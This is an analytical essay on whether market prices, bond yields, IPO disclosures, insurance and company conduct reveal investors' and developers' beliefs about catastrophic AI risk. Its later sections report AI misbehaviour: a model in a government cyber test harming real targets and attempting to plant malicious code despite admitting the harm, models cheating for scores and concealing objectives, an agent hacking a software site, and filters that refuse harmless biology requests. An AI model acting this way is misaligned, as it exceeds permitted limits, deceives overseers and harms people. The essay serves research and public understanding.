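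Prices are worth taking seriously because whoever first notices that a price does not reflect an important public fact can make money by trading on it, and the trading moves the price. The efficient market hypothesis therefore holds that prices already incorporate what the public knows. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that after the Challenger explosion, investors seem to have worked out which firm was responsible before officials released definitive information. But they did so after the shuttle had broken apart, and mortgage investors did not foresee the 2008 financial crisis.

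### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look at interest rates instead of share prices. They made their argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and developed it in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They consider transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and assume it would either make the economy grow by 30% a year or kill everyone.

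1. People save because they expect to want the money later.
2. Someone who expects to be dead has less reason to save. So does someone who expects to be far richer, because extra money will matter less to them.
3. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the savings that remain.
4. Expecting either outcome should therefore raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation.

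A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses this:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they will not live to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending to spending that rises or falls. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

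The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what interest rates would be if savers believed Hubinger. If S is the chance that humanity survives the next T years, and nobody values a repayment after extinction, the fear of extinction adds −ln(S)/T to the annual rate. The table assumes that all savers share one estimate and that all the risk falls within the next ten years.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Added to the ten-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
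|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Real interest rates have not risen by anything like 6.9 points, which shows that investors as a group do not hold the most alarming estimates. Rates can't be used to tell a 1% chance of extinction from none, because the difference would be only about a tenth of a point, and real rates often move that much for ordinary reasons.

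At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%. In Chow and colleagues' model, the rate would be 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI, and 5.9% if savers believed a well-known forecast that gave such AI about a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. The researchers concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive soon or investors were badly wrong.

In Chow and colleagues' model, raising the chance that transformative AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100% increased the 30-year interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A low rate is therefore evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI soon, but not that they would consider it safe if it came. A high rate could mean that they expected AI either to make them wealthy or to kill them.

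The evidence that real rates follow expected growth is fairly good. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth, and Chow and colleagues found similar results using forecasters' surveys from 89 countries. They found almost no direct evidence on how real rates respond to expected extinction, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

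### What interest rates have done since

Rates are no longer low, and the 30-year real rate had reached 3.19% by 23 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. That is 1.6 points higher than at the end of 2022, a larger rise than the 1.1 points the model adds for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. If the low rates of 2022 were reassuring, current rates are somewhat less so.

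But there are several other explanations. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that investors and analysts attribute much of the rise to heavy borrowing. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, against $108 billion in the whole of 2025, while governments were also running large deficits. The AI companies' own spending may therefore have pushed up the rate that was supposed to measure what others expect from AI. In March, when the 30-year rate was 2.75%, Halperin said in an interview for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that this was within historical norms and nothing like what one would see if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe.

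Managers at the largest technology companies seem to expect more. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five biggest American firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected them to spend roughly double that in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields, the returns on holding the bonds, around the release dates of new AI models, to separate the effect of AI from other influences. The July 2026 version covers 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. If AI progress made investors expect either extinction or explosive growth, yields should have risen. They fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on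 average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

The simple reading, that each release made investors slightly less worried about extinction or less hopeful about growth, leads to strange results. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added up the effects of the 2023 and 2024 releases and found that they would imply a fall of three percentage points in the annual chance of "bliss or doom". Investors would have had to put the annual chance of one or the other at 3% or more at the start of 2023, then lower their estimate while forecasters were bringing their dates forward.

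Björkegren also included models that anyone can download and modify. Yields rose by about a tenth of a point around those releases, and the combined effect of all 47 releases was close to zero. The two kinds of model use similar technology, so investors were probably not responding to how powerful or dangerous it is. They may have been responding to who would profit from it.

Other economists explain the falls without assuming that investors lost confidence in AI. Faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer, and The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of American debt by $1.3 trillion. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which automation raises growth from 2% to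 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi say that their data cannot settle which explanation is right.

Bond yields are also hard to use as a measure of catastrophic AI risk because that risk includes disasters that people survive. Someone who fears being poor after a disaster saves more, which lowers interest rates. Fear of extinction and fear of a catastrophe that kills a hundred million people could therefore push rates in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

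### Who could profit from being right

The efficient market hypothesis depends on people being able to profit when they spot a mistake in prices. Chow and colleagues thought this was possible in the bond market. They estimated that if real rates were three percentage points too low, correcting the error would shift about $1 trillion in the market for American government debt alone, and anyone who had bet against those bonds would share in the gains. They mention that the safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly that he was making this bet.

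But the bet pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to collect. If superintelligence killed everyone without much warning, an investor who had foreseen it would die before the bet paid off. Chow and colleagues reply that a sceptic of their argument has to believe both that the end would come suddenly and that investors would fail to see it coming. Many people who fear superintelligence do believe both.

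The gain from borrowing money and spending it now does not depend on other people coming to share the borrower's view of the risk, but it is small. A borrower who accepts Hubinger's figure when everyone else thinks the risk is zero would consider the interest rate on a ten-year loan about one percentage point too low, which is worth $1,000 a year on a loan of $100,000. Banks usually charge households more than a point above the government's rate, which cancels the gain.

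Share prices are even less useful for this purpose, as Andrews and Farboodi show. The price of an asset is the average of what it might pay, with each possible payment weighted by how much people would value money then. Nobody values money after extinction, so those cases add nothing to the price of any asset. Suppose a bond pays $100 in ten years and investors expect a share to pay $200. Ignoring interest, their prices are $100 and $200 if nobody fears extinction, and $80 and $160 if everybody puts its chance at 20%, so the share costs twice as much as the bond either way.

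Anthropic's value of about $2 trillion does not show that investors consider extinction unlikely. An investor who fears extinction gains nothing by selling Anthropic shares and buying shares in a supermarket chain, because extinction would make both worthless. Investors would have a reason to avoid Anthropic in particular if they expected a survivable disaster that ruined the company, but even then the share price would reflect only their own losses and leave out the harm to everyone else.

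Share prices also reflect the views of the people who choose to buy. Ten million optimistic buyers are enough to sell out a listing, even if a hundred million other people are pessimistic about it.

### What investors said about the warnings

Prices can contain information about a danger only if investors have thought about it. In September, the week that Coxon and Hubinger made headlines, Axios asked whether investors had, in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit rating agency S&P, answered "No" and said that whether a company ends civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings".

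Some thought the warnings were good for business. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on revenue and that a company promoting a share sale wants this kind of publicity. According to the article, if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves. On that reasoning, investors who believed in a serious danger short of extinction might pay more for Anthropic's shares, so a rising price could reflect greater fear of AI.

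Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, found it telling that Amodei had put a number on the danger. But Malek was far more worried about operational failures like the one at CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that opinions were "all over the map", and that some feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Amodei's company.

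Only a handful of people gave these answers, but the answers make sense for anyone whose job is to forecast returns, because a fund manager has no financial incentive to predict extinction correctly. Investors are therefore likely to know less about catastrophic risk than developers, and much of what they know comes from the developers.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's filing of 26 October gave investors an unusually long list of risks. CBS News counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

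People who fear AI might cite the warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" as an admission, now that the company's officers have signed it. The State of AI, a news site, argued in September that Anthropic had been able to talk about extinction for five years with little consequence to itself, and would soon have to state its beliefs in a document that its directors sign and four of the world's largest banks underwrite.

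The signatures add less than this suggests. American law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks of buying them. If it leaves out something important, shareholders who lose money can sue the company, its directors and the banks that handled the sale. Including a risk that never materialises has almost no downside, so lawyers include nearly everything. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Leaving out extinction after Hubinger's post would have been reckless.

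Suppose the lawyers would have included the sentence 99% of the time if Anthropic's leaders feared a catastrophe, and 90% of the time if they did not. Someone who was 50% sure that the leaders were afraid should become about 52% sure after reading the sentence. The sentence is also almost impossible to prove false, because it says "could", which would be true even if the chance were one in a million.

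The specific admissions are better evidence. According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also says the models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, so these statements damage its main selling point, and its directors would be in legal trouble if they had made them up.

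CBS News reports another risk, that new models might develop so quickly that Anthropic does not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them. All of this describes the present state of the technology, which Anthropic is in a good position to know, though it does not give a probability of catastrophe.

A prospectus also doesn't give a full account of the danger to the public, because the rules require companies to disclose what could hurt shareholders. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a warning that a failure to manage AI safety could harm the company's brand and operating results. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for them. The filing's brevity about extinction, which struck Mowshowitz, is therefore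 also weak evidence that the risk is absent.

### Insurers and nuclear power

Insurers have less reason than shareholders to be optimistic about AI. If AI succeeds, shareholders may get rich, while insurers keep only the premium. If AI causes a disaster, insurers have to pay. When insurers are reluctant to cover something, their commercial behaviour suggests that it is dangerous.

National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's prospectus as warning that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Anthropic may be unable to buy cover for some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Insurers are already writing exclusions for AI into ordinary policies.

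Insurers may be responding to AI's novelty as much as to its danger. They set premiums from records of past losses, and AI has few. They also want losses to be independent of one another, but a fault in one widely used model could hit thousands of customers on the same day. The National Law Review compares AI with hacking, which insurers first covered implicitly, then excluded, and finally covered under separate policies. Like bondholders, insurers have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to claim. Their limited cover for AI is therefore evidence only about disasters that leave survivors to compensate.

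Nuclear power is a clear example of an industry that went ahead without full insurance. In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build reactors, but insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per plant. A government study in 1957 estimated that a very unlikely worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Reactor makers such as Westinghouse told Congress they could not risk their whole business on such an accident.

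Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The government promised to pay up to $500 million on top of the insurance, and the law capped the industry's total liability for an accident at the sum of the two, $560 million. That was 8% of the worst-case property damage, and victims would have had to bear the rest unless Congress stepped in. The act was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065, although the operators now fund a much larger pool of about $16 billion themselves.

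In 1970, utilities were selling nuclear electricity partly because the law had moved most of the cost of a terrible accident onto other people, so their sales didn't show that they considered one impossible. Insurers' reluctance to cover such an accident was a sign of how large the loss could be and how little anyone knew about its probability, not that an accident was likely. The worst one at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments and legal costs.

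Westinghouse refused to go ahead without a liability cap, whereas Anthropic sells AI without one. This may not mean that Anthropic is less afraid, because Westinghouse had a large electrical business to protect, while nearly everything Anthropic has depends on AI.

### What permission to sell means

For some products, being on sale is good evidence of safety. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show regulators that a new medicine is safe, and since 1962 that it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators approve 90% of acceptable drugs and 5% of unacceptably dangerous ones. Seeing a drug on sale should then lower the estimated probability that it is dangerous from 10% to 0.6%. Regulators sometimes make mistakes, as with Vioxx, but buyers can rely on the judgment of someone other than the seller.

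Many people probably carry this habit over to AI and assume that nobody would be allowed to sell it if it were dangerous. But a company can usually release software the day it is ready, without safety approval and under a licence that disclaims most responsibility for the consequences. If developers would release 95% of safe models and 95% of dangerous ones, a release is no evidence that a model is safe.

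A European Union directive will make software sellers more liable for harm caused by products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and people injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Claimants still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

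No regulator has to approve the software before it is sold, so the directive deters companies only by making them expect to pay compensation later. A developer that knows its chatbot is likely to injure users in Europe will have more reason to hold it back, so selling one there should become slightly better evidence that the developer does not expect such injuries. It will be no better as evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to claim compensation.

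## Weighing conduct against direct evidence

Direct evidence is evidence about the technology itself, such as how a model behaves in a test. Researchers collect such evidence, so nobody has to infer the danger of AI only from who sells it or who will insure it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing sceptics of technological doom, complains that quarrels about the companies' motives have "overshadowed the necessary and careful parsing of the risk itself". The two writers are right, and although they admit that they have no special knowledge of AI, this point doesn't require any.

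### How much conduct adds

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers publish a finding that is three times as likely if AI carries a serious risk as if it does not. Someone who started with a 10% probability of serious risk, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 3 to 9, which is 25%. The companies' commercial conduct, with the likelihood ratio of 0.97 from the earlier example, then lowers the probability to about 24.4%. The order makes no difference, since counting the conduct first gives 9.7%, which the finding then raises to the same 24.4%.

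The table's last column, which assumes that no worried company would ever sell, points the other way, with a ratio of 0.5.

| Direct evidence | Probability of serious risk | After adding conduct (ratio 0.97) | After adding conduct (ratio 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| A finding three times as likely if the risk is serious | 25% | 24.5% | 14.3% |
| A finding three times as likely if it is not | 3.6% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

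Even in the last column, the estimate ends above its starting point of 10%, so conduct does not fully offset one alarming finding of this strength. It could on more extreme assumptions. The assumptions most favourable to the argument from commercial conduct, which lowered 10% to 1.2%, would lower 25% to 3.5%. But they require worried leaders to stop selling 95% of the time, which is hard to believe given the race between developers and the history of other industries.

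Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the finding and the conduct are independent pieces of evidence. They may not be, because leaders read the same research as everyone else. If an outsider knew everything the leaders knew, the leaders' beliefs and sales would add no evidence, and the estimate would stay at 25%. In practice leaders know some things that outsiders don't, so their conduct can still shift the estimate a little.

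Counting dependent evidence twice can distort an estimate much more than ignoring conduct. In the earlier example, learning that leaders are worried has a ratio of 1.75. Someone whose estimate is 25% after reading the alarming finding might then hear a leader express worry about it, count that as new evidence, and move to 37%. If the leader had no other reason to worry, the estimate should stay at 25%. A sceptic makes the same mistake by counting both a reassuring safety test and the release that the company approved because of that test.

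### What researchers found in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately left the test environment connected to the internet, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off.

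The model had described its target as a fictional character in the exercise, so the episode could have been an honest mistake about where the test ended. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this by rerunning the episode in a simulation that could not reach anyone real. They stopped the model just before the harmful step and edited its summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

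After about four additions, the model usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still went ahead every time the researchers let it continue. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 trials.

This is worrying because anyone who judged the model by questioning it would have been satisfied with its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not test this without knowing how Anthropic trained it. Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models they compared often went ahead despite stating that doing so would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never did. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, but the researchers think part of the improvement may come from the model recognising that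 it was in a test.

Other research from 2026 is more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Afterwards the models almost never misbehaved in tests where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, even though advising someone else is a very different task. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. So some kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations, and the researchers had some success in identifying which.

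In December Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because developers sometimes find training that carries over but cannot yet rely on it. The British tests show how wide the gap can be in a model that was among the most capable of its time.

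Christiano (2026), in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from evidence of this kind. He argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it better. He thinks the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%.

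Those missing elements matter because an agent that breaks rules to win a test may be dangerous without wanting anything that would lead it to kill people. Nobody has yet seen a model that combines the skill and the ambition to do so. The 50% estimate is therefore a judgment about how present faults will develop, and other experts who have seen the same incidents reach far lower figures. But they can argue with Christiano about specific points, such as whether punishing cheating teaches models to conceal it, and run experiments to test them.

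Advertising can't settle questions such as whether alignment training carries over reliably to long tasks, because OpenAI would have sold the same advertisements in ChatGPT either way. If the training did carry over reliably, Järviniemi and colleagues would probably have seen Mythos 5 stop.

### An evaluator's judgment

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, examines AI companies' own evidence about risk, which offers an alternative to inferring risk from their conduct. METR began this work with a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger that AI agents inside these companies could start running outside anyone's control. The report sorts the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

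Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out an argument in steps that a reader can challenge one at a time. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. If these steps fail, it argues, safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

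ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's account of the 186 pages, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also worsened its rating in one category of chemical and biological risk, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier. Claude was on sale throughout, so an outsider who watched only the sales would have learned nothing about either change.

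Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of a catastrophe from its July models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

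This review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

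METR is not fully independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics worry about its reliance on Anthropic's cooperation, and that one co-author of its November research received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends who work at them. These ties would probably make its reviews too favourable to Anthropic. METR's staff also belong to a community that worries about AI more than most people do, which could bias them the other way.

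A reader who accepts METR's judgment might be about as reassured about current models as someone who notices that Claude is on sale everywhere. But METR gives a reason, the models' limited capabilities, so the reader can tell when to stop being reassured. That reason gets weaker with every more capable model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Hubinger also considers the risk from present models low, so METR's finding does not contradict his warning.

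### The sceptics' technical arguments

People who think the risk is overstated have much better arguments than the companies' sales. Newport's main argument is that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build the superintelligence their staff fear. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that nobody knows how to make one, or even whether one is possible, and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. The companies expect their models to find the missing ideas by programming better versions of themselves. Newport considers this a way to talk about science fiction without engaging with technical details. He blames the Hugging Face hack on reckless experiments.

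This argument depends on whether AI can speed up AI research enough to supply the missing ideas, and researchers have begun to measure that. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones, they concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests, and that most of the increase came from AI models' help. OpenAI then published richer data on a similar measure and found only a small increase at its own lab.

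Neither result settles the matter. A doubled pace falls far short of a runaway process, in which each improvement makes the next come faster. Recent gains have also depended on enormous increases in spending that may not continue. But Newport's claim in September that self-improvement was mainly a figure of speech is harder to defend since OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October with a completely new construction. He could still be right that superintelligence needs kinds of ideas that today's models cannot supply.

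Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the case for extinction made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that training gives an AI strange preferences which nobody intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the start-up Mechanize, make several objections:

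- The theory makes no clear prediction about existing models, so nothing that these models do can refute it. Millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.
- Evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain does. The training of a neural network adjusts every connection directly, so developers should get something much closer to what they train for.
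- There will be no single moment when AI goes from harmless to unstoppable. Microsoft cannot take over the world, but nobody could easily shut it down either. AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can notice problems and fix them, as they did between the first GPT model and GPT-5.

The first objection is the weakest because, as one reader replied, some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and an argument that they will appear can be sound without past examples. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right to expect a theory about training to make predictions about existing models. Without such predictions, an outsider has little reason to choose one account of superintelligence over another.

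Evidence from 2026 bears on their other objections. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 to avoid harming people, but it harmed simulated people while admitting, when asked, that this was wrong. So developers do not always get what they train for. However, the behaviour resembled a very human failing. Järviniemi and colleagues describe it as motivated reasoning, because the model kept finding bad reasons to believe that its victims were imaginary. That fits the claim by Barnett and colleagues that the faults of current models resemble our own, though another reader pointed out that a superintelligence with selfish human motives would hardly be safe.

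The incident also supports their view that problems show up early, while people can still fix them. The institute tightened its tests, and Anthropic's next models attacked less. How well this keeps working depends on whether the newer models have improved or have just become better at noticing tests. If models behave well only when they think someone is watching, developers will miss some problems, and the method that made cars and planes safe will work less well for AI. Whether the models have improved is probably the most important open question between the two sides.

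Narayanan and Kapoor, who welcomed the companies' turn towards ordinary products in 2024, make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what an AI system can do from the power that people give it. Organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and usually want to see it work on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A system that dangerously misunderstood its instructions should therefore fail before it could do much damage. They also argue that people can control imperfect AI with familiar methods, such as monitoring it, limiting what it can access and installing automatic cut-offs.

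The British incident partly supports their view. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that test environments must stop a model from doing harm even when it tries to, and a test without internet access would have protected everyone. But Mythos 5 and the agents that hacked Hugging Face were being tested by people who wanted to find out how much the models could do, not working for cautious customers. Slow adoption by businesses gives little protection against accidents inside laboratories, and Hubinger and Coxon mostly fear what developers will build there.

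Future tests could show that any of these arguments is wrong. Newport's argument would be weaker if AI research sped up year after year with no extra money or computing. A fault that survived every attempt to correct it would count against Barnett and colleagues' argument. Commercial conduct offers no comparable test, because the companies would probably sell in the same way whether or not AI posed a catastrophic risk.

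### When conduct deserves weight

Conduct matters most when outsiders cannot see the direct evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research is moving. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but the public still cannot examine the report's conclusion.

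Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is a general problem. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and wants companies and evaluators to publish far more of the evidence. Until they do, what a company does after seeing its own results may be the only sign of what it found.

OpenAI's conduct in August shows how publishing direct evidence can make a company's conduct less informative. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, because one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face. To someone who knew only about the slowdown, it would have been a strong hint that something had gone wrong. But METR investigated the hack and published a detailed report, and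 Cotra says that anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can. The slowdown adds very little to what such a reader knows about the danger, though it may still be informative about OpenAI.

Acts also deserve more weight when they require a company to sacrifice something, and people disagree about which of Anthropic's acts did. In October Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, listed conduct that he thought was at odds with the company's image. Amodei replied with his own list, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces. Calvin's list included $500 billion of computing deals, large spending on automating AI research, and dropping the promise to pause. Amodei's included waiting from February to June to put Anthropic's Mythos-class models on general sale, which he thinks used up much of a several-month lead, and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled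 companies.

Much of Calvin's list is weak evidence about what Anthropic believes, because a company in this business would probably buy computing power and drop awkward promises whether or not it was afraid. Amodei calls the computing deals ordinary business. Some of Amodei's own examples also have other explanations. Mowshowitz agrees that they came at a substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did.

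The most informative item on either list may be Anthropic's filters on biology questions. They block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise that their own models are more permissive. Amodei says the company keeps the filters because trials of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon gave worrying results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would keep such filters 60% of the time if its trials had been alarming, and 10% of the time if they had not, perhaps out of fear of lawsuits. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the trials had been alarming should raise it to 40%. Ordinary selling could justify only a much smaller change, because companies would be about as likely to do it either way.

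The filters suggest that Anthropic found a danger of misuse by people. They are not evidence that an AI would try to take control. A company's conduct is usually informative about the specific danger it responds to, so an observer should ask what the company would do differently if that danger were absent.

Conduct could also be good evidence of safety if a company did something that only a company confident in its models would do. For example, a developer could let evaluators publish whatever they found, including the evidence behind a decision to release, or accept much more liability for harm than the law requires. A company that expected its models to fail would have good reason to avoid either. Resuming sales would be weaker evidence, since Anthropic will be under pressure to end its suspension of new releases whether or not it gets better at detecting misuse.
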